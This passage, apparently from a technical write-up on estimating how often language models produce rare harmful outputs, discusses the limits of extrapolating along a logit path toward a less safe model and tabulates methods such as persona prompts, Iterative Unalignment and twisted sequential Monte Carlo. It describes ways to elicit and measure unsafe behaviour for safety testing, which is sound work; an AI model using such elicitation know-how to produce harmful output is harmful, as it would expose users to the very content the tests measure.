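The straight line was observed for this pair of models, at compliance rates below 50%, and no theory guarantees that it continues down to the original model. It could fail if the two models misbehave in different ways. In the two-route example, insults make up only a tenth of the default model's profanity. If the less safe model only produces insults, the tester sees insults become rarer along the path and extrapolates to a rate ten times too low. Larger samples at each step would make the line more precise but would not correct this error.

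In principle, a persona prompt could replace the less safe model, since it also gives a second set of logits for the same text. The tester would then not need another model, but would have to check again whether the line is straight.

### The methods side by side

The rates in the last column come from different tasks, models and standards of accuracy, so they show how far researchers have checked each method, not which is best. The set-up column covers the work before the final sampling.

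| Method | Access to the model | Set-up | Example hits or graded score | Unbiased | Rarest rate checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | System prompt, and log-probabilities of given text | Writing and testing prompts, up to about 20,000 samples for a pool of 1,024 | Neither | Yes | About 1 in 100,000, with estimates typically dozens of times too low |
| Iterative Unalignment | Weights, with training | 38,400 training samples for each word event | No hits, but a surrogate | Yes | About 1 in a billion, for single words on small models |
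| Markov chains with umbrella sampling | Sampling from a chosen beginning | Choosing the tilts and running a chain for each | Graded score | No, but consistent | About 1 in 100,000, for single words |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Next-token probabilities | Training a twist | Hits for training, or a graded score in a multilevel version | Yes | About 1 in 80,000, for toxic stories |
| Weighted Ensemble | Sampling from a chosen beginning, and activations for the better bins | Choosing bins and checkpoints, with no training | Graded score, at least for the later bins | Yes | About 1 in 80,000, for toxic stories |
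| Logit path extrapolation | Logits of the model and of a less safe version | Finding or making the less safe version | Neither, if that version often shows the behaviour | No | About 1 in 100,000, for sorting requests only |
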